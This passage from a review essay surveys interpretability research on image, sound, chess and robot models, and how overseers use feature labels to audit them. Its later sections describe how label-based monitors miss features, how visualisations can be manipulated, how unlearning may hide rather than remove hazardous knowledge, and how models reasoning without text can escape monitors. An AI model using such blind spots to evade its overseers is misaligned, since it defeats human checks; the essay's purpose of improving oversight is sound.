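The overlap also depends on the pictures. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) sorted the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures by how much four image models agreed about each one. Agreement between image and language models was up to twice as high for pictures on which the image models agreed as for the others. The collection was again small, so the result provides little evidence about fine detail.

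Some of the similarity between models may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure gives inflated scores, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but untrained networks can't have converged on the structure of reality.

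The surviving evidence supports broad labels, such as "car", more than finer ones, such as "car seen from the left". Even the evidence for broad labels comes almost entirely from ordinary pictures. A network that recognises elephants by their skin and another that recognises them by their shape could agree about nearly every ordinary photograph but disagree about a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

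## New words and examples in place of existing words

Familiar words can mislead readers about a machine concept. Researchers could instead coin a new word for each concept, or show people examples without naming it. A new word still has to be explained, and in practice researchers often explain it with examples.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need *neologisms*, or new words, to understand AI. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, sharing some concepts but also having some that the other lacks. One possible machine-only concept is the idea behind the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 in a 2016 match, a move that surprised experts and was unlike the usual play of top humans. Even concepts that seem to be shared probably differ when examined closely.

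A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" fits almost everything, so it conveys very little. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim compare the overly specific word to a full account of a network's calculations, and "thing" to testing only the network's outputs. New words for concepts would fall in between, and people could combine them with existing words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

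They also hope that new words will reduce confirmation bias. OpenAI once found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept sentiment$_M$ would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment. This is plausible but untested, and readers may soon ignore the subscript. An unfamiliar name would be harder to misread, but SAE features already have such names. The name "feature 6,909" creates no false expectations because it doesn't describe what the feature does.

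### Three objections

One objection is that existing words are enough if people use more of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary words, but reply that this could be as awkward as describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Their reply shows that new words are convenient, but not that people can't understand AI without them, as their title suggests. They also point out that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, so someone still has to supply the description or the examples.

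Another objection is that the difference will disappear as models improve. The reply is that inputs that fool only machines will probably persist, and that superhuman systems are likely to widen the gap. The evidence from chess is mixed. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its internal activity. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network with a grandmaster-level rating of 2750 that drops close to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. The reply also depends on the assumption that superhuman performance involves new concepts, when some of it may come from faster calculation.

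A third view is that researchers need a complete map of a model's circuits and what each one does. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that this is feasible for large models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of it. This comparison is limited because the worm's wiring diagram doesn't show what each part does, whereas the proposed map would. But every entry in the proposed map would need a name or description, so completing it would increase the need for good words.

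### A learned word for a picture

Researchers can teach a model a new word without changing the rest of the model. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, did this for an image generator with a method called *textual inversion*. It needs three to five pictures of something, such as a particular teapot:

1. Add a placeholder word $S_*$ to the vocabulary. Its vector $v$ starts as a copy of the vector for a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture".
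2. Put the word in a neutral sentence, such as "A photo of $S_*$".
3. Add random noise to one of the pictures and have the generator predict the noise, given the sentence.
4. Adjust $v$ to reduce the error, leave everything else in the model frozen, and repeat.

The result is

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\theta(y))\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the generator's prediction of it, $z_t$ the noisy picture in compressed form, $t$ the noise level and $c_\theta(y)$ the encoded sentence. The word then works in new sentences, such as "an oil painting of $S_*$".

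Gal and colleagues also asked people to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, in at most 12 or 30 words. With these captions, the generator usually captured the main features but missed details such as the colour pattern on a teapot, which it reproduced better with the learned word. The comparison suggests that one learned vector can hold detail that a short description leaves out, although it relied on sample pictures and a better generator might have made more use of the captions. Only the model can use that detail directly, so a person still needs a picture to know what the teapot looks like.

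A learned vector doesn't always behave like a word. In *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (2023), a vector trained only to match a picture's CLIP embedding fell in a sparse part of the space, unlike anything CLIP was trained on, and didn't combine properly with other words. Researchers can also choose how abstract a learned word is. *Multiresolution Textual Inversion* (2022) learned several words, each capturing a different amount of detail, for a version of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* made of small objects.

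A researcher could also use textual inversion to create a word for a feature, by training the word on the pictures that activate the feature most. The word would also represent anything else those pictures had in common, such as birds in the pictures for a feature that represents branches.

### Can a model explain its new word?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. They froze the model and trained one new vector per word on 2,100 examples. Each example paired a question, followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", with an answer that had the desired property, such as being short. They then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on incorrect answers, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training examples included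 no definition.

To check such explanations, they put the explanation in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. If $x$ is the measured amount of a property, the score is

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{ordinary}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

which is 0% for the model's ordinary answers and 100% for answers like those in the training data.

| Property | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
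|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations did nearly as well as the words themselves, but a stronger model, Gemini, wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Those answers could show the property a word stood for as well as describe it, so some of the explanations may reflect how Gemini saw Gemma behave rather than how Gemma described the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

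The test also measures an explanation's effect on a model, which can differ from its meaning to a person. One synonym that Gemma gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Someone who read "lack" as a definition would probably not guess that it meant brevity. Similarly, the long explanation for wrong answers calls for random strings of characters and misspellings, so a reader would expect nonsense rather than incorrect answers. People can therefore misread a model's explanation, just as they can misread a researcher's label. A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), found that the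 model sometimes explained a new word with other words it had made up.

Most of the words stood for things people already understand, such as flattery. One exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma gave such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with the learned word. The word gave people some control over this property, but they didn't learn from it what makes an answer probable to Gemini.

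Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier tried to learn a machine concept in this way, by training a word, good$_M$, on answers that Gemma had scored high or low. When they asked for "extremely good$_M$" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good$_M$". A recipe written for the first request was effusive, while the second request produced a refusal. The researchers worked out what the word meant by reading these answers, so they also relied on examples.

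In all of this work the model can read the new word but can't write it, because the researchers train only the word's input vector. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the vector the model needs to produce the word, and a shared vocabulary would require both vectors.

### Teaching grandmasters without words

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from a study that used no new words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four current or former world champions.

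AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and recorded its internal activity after each move $t$ as $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$. They then looked for a direction $v$ that was consistently more active in the preferred continuation:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

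Minimising the sum of absolute values keeps most entries of $v$ at zero. (A vector of only zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice they need a margin.) To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept and tested whether it chose better moves in new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
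- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild $v$ from the main directions of AlphaZero's activity on its own games, and then from those for human games. They kept $v$ only if its own games always gave the better copy, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

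| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any set of changes that fits these counts. The gain is still more than twice 0.3, so it probably wasn't just luck.

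It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although players at this level do so routinely. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped test this. The grandmasters had no such control, but the AI student did, and it learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

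The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises another doubt. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Grandmasters know the idea of provoking a weakness, so they may miss the bishop attack because they can't calculate as far as AlphaZero, not because they lack a concept. This could well explain their low scores before teaching, but it explains their improvement less easily, since looking at a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world champion much better at calculating.

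Examples from AlphaZero therefore probably helped the experts choose more of its moves. The study is weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted. It also complicates the case for new words, because the grandmasters had no word for whatever they learned.

### Real and synthesised examples

For an image model, the simplest examples are the real pictures that activate a feature most. The main alternative is *feature visualisation*, in which a program starts with random noise and adjusts it to activate the feature as strongly as possible. In principle, this removes accidental background such as the bird beside the branch.

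Real pictures have helped people more than synthesised ones. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) showed people one kind of example and asked which of two new pictures would strongly activate the feature. They were right 92% of the time with real pictures and 82% with synthesised ones. Guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with real pictures. Synthesised pictures clearly help, but a researcher who has real ones should probably show those first.

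Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes synthesised pictures in the same way as real ones. They used the output neurons of Inception-V1, whose classes are known, and compared the activity that each kind of picture caused at every layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two real pictures of the same class, and 0 is that between real pictures of different classes. For the first two thirds of the network, a synthesised picture was about as similar to real pictures of its own class as to those of any other, with a score near 0, and the score rose only in the last third. A synthesised picture of a cat therefore activates the cat neuron largely by a different route from a photograph of a cat. This test covered one network and one standard method, but it casts doubt on such pictures as explanations of how a network processes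 photographs. They also showed that someone with access to a model can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its accuracy.

They also proved a limit on what extreme examples can guarantee. Suppose a neuron's activity runs from 0 to 1, and someone knows only which pictures produce those two values. Guessing 0.5 for every other picture is never wrong by more than 0.5, and no other method can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. One neuron might respond to all dogs and another only to one exact picture of a dog, yet the same pictures could produce the highest and lowest activity in both. This is a worst-case result, so people may still predict real features well. The same reasoning applies to real photographs if a researcher shows only the extremes, which is a good reason to include pictures that produce medium activity.

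Newer methods produce clearer pictures. In one study, 58 participants understood the pictures from *VITAL* (2025) better than those from earlier methods. But the network can still process an easily understood picture through an unusual path, so a picture's clarity and the way the network processes it need separate tests.

The monkey study by Lad and colleagues relied on predicted responses. A more direct test is to show synthesised pictures to the system they are meant to explain. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used a model to make pictures that should activate chosen regions of the human brain, then showed them to people in a brain scanner. The results supported the method, although a picture that activates a region may not show everything the region responds to.

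Examples are especially useful for sound, since words for timbre are vague. But people have to hear clips one at a time, whereas they can take in ten pictures at a glance, and by the tenth clip they may have forgotten details of the first. Synthesised sounds can help. In Singh and colleagues' study, listeners matched clips from MusicGen without needing a label. Synthesised sounds can also fail completely. Many of those that Feather and colleagues matched to a speech model's late-stage activity were just noise to people.

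### Sorting without stating a rule

Someone who has learned from examples may be able to sort new cases correctly without knowing how to explain it. One grandmaster improved from none to two out of four on the concept that includes the bishop puzzle, although Schut and colleagues themselves struggled to describe that concept. They suggest it involves using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but admit that it may not be clear what its puzzles have in common.

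A person who sorts examples correctly has some rule that works for the cases tested, but it may not be the model's rule. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which people see pictures that activate a neuron strongly and others that hardly activate it, then choose which of two new pictures has the feature the neuron responds to. The pictures that hardly activate the neuron show corn, so people can easily get the right answer by ruling out the new picture that shows corn, without knowing what the feature is. As a check, the researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones that reveal little or nothing about the feature. If the task measured understanding, people should then do no better than chance.

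If a person can correctly sort examples on which the likely rules for what activates a feature disagree, they understand the feature in a practical sense, much as people know a friend's face. They can predict what the feature will do, which they couldn't do from many labels. Knowing a stated rule isn't always better, since someone could memorise the formula for an edge detector and still be unable to pick out the pictures that activate it.

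However, a stated rule lets people work out what should happen in cases they have never seen, and lets others check their reasoning. If someone who has learned to predict when a network's "elephant" neuron responds can say "it responds to grey, wrinkled skin", a colleague can suggest testing it on an image of a cat with elephant skin, which nobody may think of doing if the rule is left unstated.

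## What this means for overseeing multimodal systems

An overseer is anyone who has to decide whether a system is safe to use, such as its developer, an outside auditor or a hospital buying a diagnostic tool. Nobody has time to study the pictures behind every feature, so overseers rely on the labels. How much harm a bad label does depends on what they use it for:

| Use | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
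| Searching for features by name | The feature has no label, a wrong label, or a label in words the overseer didn't try |
| Watching a named feature while the system runs | The feature is inactive in some dangerous cases, or active in many harmless ones |
| Removing or strengthening a named feature | The feature has little effect on the output, or other features carry the same information |
| Reporting that something is absent | Any of the problems with searching, or the model holds the information outside the features that the overseer examined |

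Reports that a feature is absent are the most exposed to error because a search that finds nothing gives the overseer no pictures to check. When a search returns the wrong feature, the pictures that activate it will often show the mistake. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that looking inside models can demonstrate that one is misaligned, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little."

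### Missing 16 features out of 40

Suppose a developer has promised that a vision model won't identify people by their faces, but 40 of its features help it do so. Of these, 32 (80%) have labels, and 24 of those labels (75%) are right. Searching the labels for face identification finds those 24 features and misses the other 16, of which eight have no label and eight have a wrong one, such as "beard".

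The list of 24 features may look convincing, and nothing on it suggests that others exist. If the overseer removes all 24, the remaining 16 may still be enough to identify people. Better labels would help a lot. If 95% of the features had labels and 95% of those labels were right, the search would miss only about four of the 40. If Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function holds for vision encoders in general, that is a reason to think such figures are possible.

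Now suppose the overseer doesn't know whether the model can identify faces and thinks there is a 10% chance that it can. Suppose also that the ability would depend on a single feature, that a search would find this feature 60% of the time, and that the search never gives a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4.3\%.$$

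If a search would catch an existing problem only 15% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's auditor found the hidden motive, then finding nothing lowers the chance that there is a problem only from 10% to 8.6%.

If the ability depended on three features, and the search had an independent 60% chance of finding each, it would miss all three only 6.4% of the time. But the misses are probably correlated, because a CLIP-based method may mislabel every feature that represents a property captions seldom mention.

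### Finding spurious cues by name

Searching by name can uncover real problems. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe a tool that searches a vision model for a phrase or picture. For each neuron, it takes the parts of pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, embeds them with a model such as CLIP and averages the results into one vector $\theta$. The score for a phrase with embedding $p$ is

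$$\cos(p, \theta) - \cos(e, \theta),$$

where $e$ is the embedding of an empty phrase. If no phrase on the list fits a neuron better than the empty one does, the neuron gets no label.

The researchers searched a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for "person" and found neurons for hijabs and for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text overlaid on pictures. Skin colour and overlaid text are *spurious cues*, features that often accompany the right answer in the training pictures but have nothing to do with it. Someone who sees only the output "steel drum" cannot tell that the network relied on a person's skin colour.

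People found other cues only by looking at neurons that had no labels. Three neurons that mattered for the class "ox" fitted none of the phrases on the list. Their pictures showed that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. These cues are easy to name, but they weren't on the list, so an overseer who read only the labels would have missed them.

Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether such cues affected the network's answers. They generated pictures without an ox and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. With one cue at a time (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the real photographs scored higher more than 98% of the time. When a picture combined all three, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the pictures. Testing the cues only separately would have understated the problem. The researchers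 also checked 26 other classes and found that the network relied on spurious or background cues in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver".

In the same study, Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron that matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, and they treat this as a gap in the network's knowledge. They may be right, but several neurons could represent a breed together, just as CLIP could recognise San Francisco without a "San Francisco" neuron. Training a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to tell the breeds apart would be a better test.

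### Removing the named neurons wasn't enough

Dreyer and colleagues also examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. They labelled its neurons with a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin. Some neurons represented signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil over a mole. But red skin and blue plasters also counted strongly against melanoma in the network's output, and rulers counted slightly towards it. A patient with a plaster near a dangerous mole could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

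The researchers tried to fix this by removing the 40 neurons labelled with such cues from the 512 in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the cues. Adding a red tint to pictures without melanoma still lowered accuracy by over 20%. The last layer now depended on the other 472 neurons, so some of them must have carried the effect of the tint. The network became much less sensitive only when the researchers retrained it with artificial versions of the cues added to random pictures.

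The labels correctly showed what was wrong with the network but not every neuron involved. If an overseer had removed the 40 neurons and then checked only that no neuron with a suspicious label remained, they would have approved a network that still had the fault. The red-tint test revealed the fault because it measured the network's answers.

Removal can also fail in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

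### Do detectors trained on text work on pictures and sound?

Developers have far more experience with harmful text than with harmful pictures or recordings, so they may hope to reuse a detector trained on text. *OmniGuard* (2025) provides some evidence that this can work. It describes a separate detector that checks text, pictures, video and audio for unsafe content. When the researchers left one of these out of training, the detector still recognised much of the unsafe content in it. Leaving out text made the detector worse at judging spoken versions of written prompts, which suggests that it had been using what it learned from the written ones.

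In an ordinary multimodal model, an internal danger signal that responds to text may not respond to pictures. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful text reliably activates the processing that leads a model to refuse, while risky picture–text combinations often don't. The researchers took directions from the model's activity on harmful text and added them to its activity on risky picture–text inputs it had failed to refuse. Many of these directions made refusal much more likely.

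So the model could act on the signal, but the picture–text inputs hadn't activated it strongly enough. An overseer who watched that direction, perhaps under the label "harmful request", could see little activity and conclude that the input was safe. The experiment doesn't show that the model had recognised the danger in the picture, because the researchers supplied the signal themselves.

*SafeNexus* (2026) reports a similar weakness in neurons shared across text, pictures and sound. These neurons responded only weakly to harmful inputs at first, but more strongly in all three modalities after extra training. The improvement carried over to video, which the extra training hadn't included. A model may therefore have shared features that need adjustment before they are useful for detecting harmful inputs.

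A change based on text alone can also be too strong for a model that takes pictures. *SGM* (2025) took a method of suppressing harmful output that was learned from text alone and applied it to a model that takes both pictures and text. The method tended to cut the model's answers short, and it reduced the model's general usefulness more than a method adjusted on picture–text examples did.

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) studies pictures and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a photograph of a house with the words "away until Sunday" could tip off burglars. An overseer who monitors a "house" feature and a "holiday" feature would find nothing unusual about either. The study also found that detectors trained only to give the right verdict transferred poorly to other kinds of harm. Rewarding a model for identifying the evidence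 in each modality and connecting it improved transfer slightly.

Even for text, choosing features by their descriptions isn't usually the most accurate way to build a detector. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in language models partly by their automatic descriptions. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, descriptions let an overseer start without collecting any examples.

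### Robot movements and verbs

Robot models present a different problem, because the parts an overseer would want to name may not correspond to any verb. Many of these models choose movements from a fixed list of codes, much as a language model chooses words. The networks that create the codes usually learn only to reproduce movements accurately, but movements that are numerically close can need different verbs, and movements that are far apart may fit the same one.

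*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much information such codes contain about the verb describing a movement. It used 27,271 recordings of a robot arm controlled by people, with movements described using 17 different verbs. The original movements contained an estimated 1.26 bits of information about the verb. All three standard kinds of code contained less, and the loss generally grew with stronger compression.

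They then trained new codes, also requiring that a language model be able to work out the original instruction from them. One new code was used for flipping 98% of the time, so "flip" would be a reasonable label for it. The standard codes had no such match. In one standard version, nearly all the movements covered by the new code shared a single code with many other actions.

Robots that used the new codes succeeded in 71.9% of 96 simulated attempts, while otherwise identical robots with standard codes succeeded in 42.7%. So making the codes fit language better needn't make a robot worse at its task. Li and colleagues don't show that the clearer codes caused the improvement, and they tested only a small model trained on one dataset.

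Even the new codes don't give an overseer a reliable list of actions. The 98% figure doesn't show what share of all flips use that code, so an alarm based on it could miss many flips. A classifier identifying the verb scored 39.1 out of 100 with the new codes and 37.3 with the standard ones, but 53.0 with the original movements. A correct verb also leaves out a lot that matters for safety, such as whether a robot that "put" a glass down did so gently or hard enough to break it.

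### Information that doesn't pass through the words

Someone overseeing a model that answers questions about pictures might examine only the model's activity at the words of the question, where existing tools for language models work best. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) show what this could miss. They gave a model the same question with two different pictures, then replaced its activity at the words of the question with activity from the run with the other picture. If the answer changed to match the other picture, the model had been relying on information held at those words.

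When the model was asked to name an object in a natural photograph, 96.7% of its answers still matched the original picture. Object identity went straight from the picture's visual tokens to the position where the model begins its answer. When the prompt listed possible answers, however, this information passed partly through the text. For questions about how two objects were arranged, 91.4% of the answers changed to match the other picture.

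If a model does part of its reasoning in image-like vectors instead of words, those steps would leave no text to read, and tools that examine only text positions could miss them. Salazar and colleagues didn't study such models, but they found that visual information can affect an answer without first appearing at the words of the question.

Tests that block part of a model can be misleading. When the researchers blocked the direct route for object identity, the information went through the text instead, and the model still answered correctly. An overseer could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't normally use the direct route. Replacing the model's activity with activity from another picture avoids much of this problem, because the normal route stays open.

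### Simple features look more important

Overseers who can't examine every feature will probably start with those that account for most of a model's activity. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain why this can favour simple features over complex ones that matter just as much. They discuss a small network trained to make two separate yes-or-no judgements about the same input, one based on a simple property and the other on a complicated one. The network made both judgements perfectly on new inputs, but the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in its activity just before the output, and the complicated one for about 5%.

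The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first. It narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the complicated property first. Networks can also represent a complicated property in several ways, which spreads its effect over more dimensions. Even the neurons that carried information about the complicated property usually responded more strongly to the simple one, so someone labeling those neurons by their activity could easily name the wrong property.

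SAEs may well have the same bias, because their training penalises squared error. In this network, leaving out the complicated property would add about a tenth as much squared error as leaving out the simple one. Labelled features could therefore explain 95% of a model's activity and still omit half of what the model does. In a self-driving car, for example, "pedestrian" might be a strong feature and "about to step into the road" a weak one, although the decision to brake depends on both.

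The main example is a small artificial network, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks. The 5% figure won't apply to every model, but it shows that the amount of activity a feature accounts for is a poor measure of how much it matters.

### Why labels are still worth using

An imperfect label can still lead an overseer to ask the right question. The label "palm tree" gives the overseer a reason to test whether the network mistakes palm trees for oxen, by showing it palm trees without an ox, though the label alone doesn't prove that it does. A wrong label wastes one experiment, but without any labels the overseer might never think of that test.

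Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that descriptions from a natural language autoencoder helped researchers find the training data responsible. Such descriptions often contain false details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in language models.

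An overseer can confirm a label for an image model's feature by editing pictures and by changing the feature itself. Neither test can reveal a feature that the search missed.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that tools for translating language models' internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

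That statement, from December 3, 2026, concerns language models. Overseers of image and sound models have fewer tools, since nobody appears to have published a natural language autoencoder for those models' encoders. Compute is also a limit. In May, Anthropic said its autoencoders wrote hundreds of tokens for every vector they described, which made them impractical for large-scale monitoring.

### What an honest report would include

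"The model has no feature for identifying faces" claims more than a search by name can establish. A report should state how much of the model the labels cover, how well they did in tests and what remains unlabelled. Here is an invented example for a search that found nothing:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search | 25 English phrases, compared with the labels of all labelled features |
| Share labelled | 80% of features, which account for 70% of the activity |
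| SAE error | 10% of the activity, which no feature reproduces |
| Test of labels | 150 of 200 randomly chosen labels correctly predicted the feature's response to edited pictures |
| Test of role | Changing the feature had the expected effect on the output for 90 of those 150 |
| Inputs tested | Photographs only, with no drawings, written names or video |
| Test of the search | Found 9 of 15 abilities that colleagues had secretly trained into copies of the model |
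| Unlabelled remainder | Removing all unlabelled features changed 12% of the model's answers |

Testing the search matters most when the search finds nothing, because the test estimates how often it would succeed if there were something to find. Fifteen trials are too few for a precise estimate, since 9 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Abilities deliberately trained into a model may also be easier to find than those that develop by accident.

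When a search finds something, a second labelling method can help estimate how much the search missed. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. Suppose one method finds 24 relevant features, another finds 20, and 12 of these are found by both. The second method found half of the first method's features, so its 20 are probably about half of the total, or around 40. This assumes that the two methods miss features independently. Two methods that both rely on CLIP would tend to miss the same features, which would make the estimate too low.
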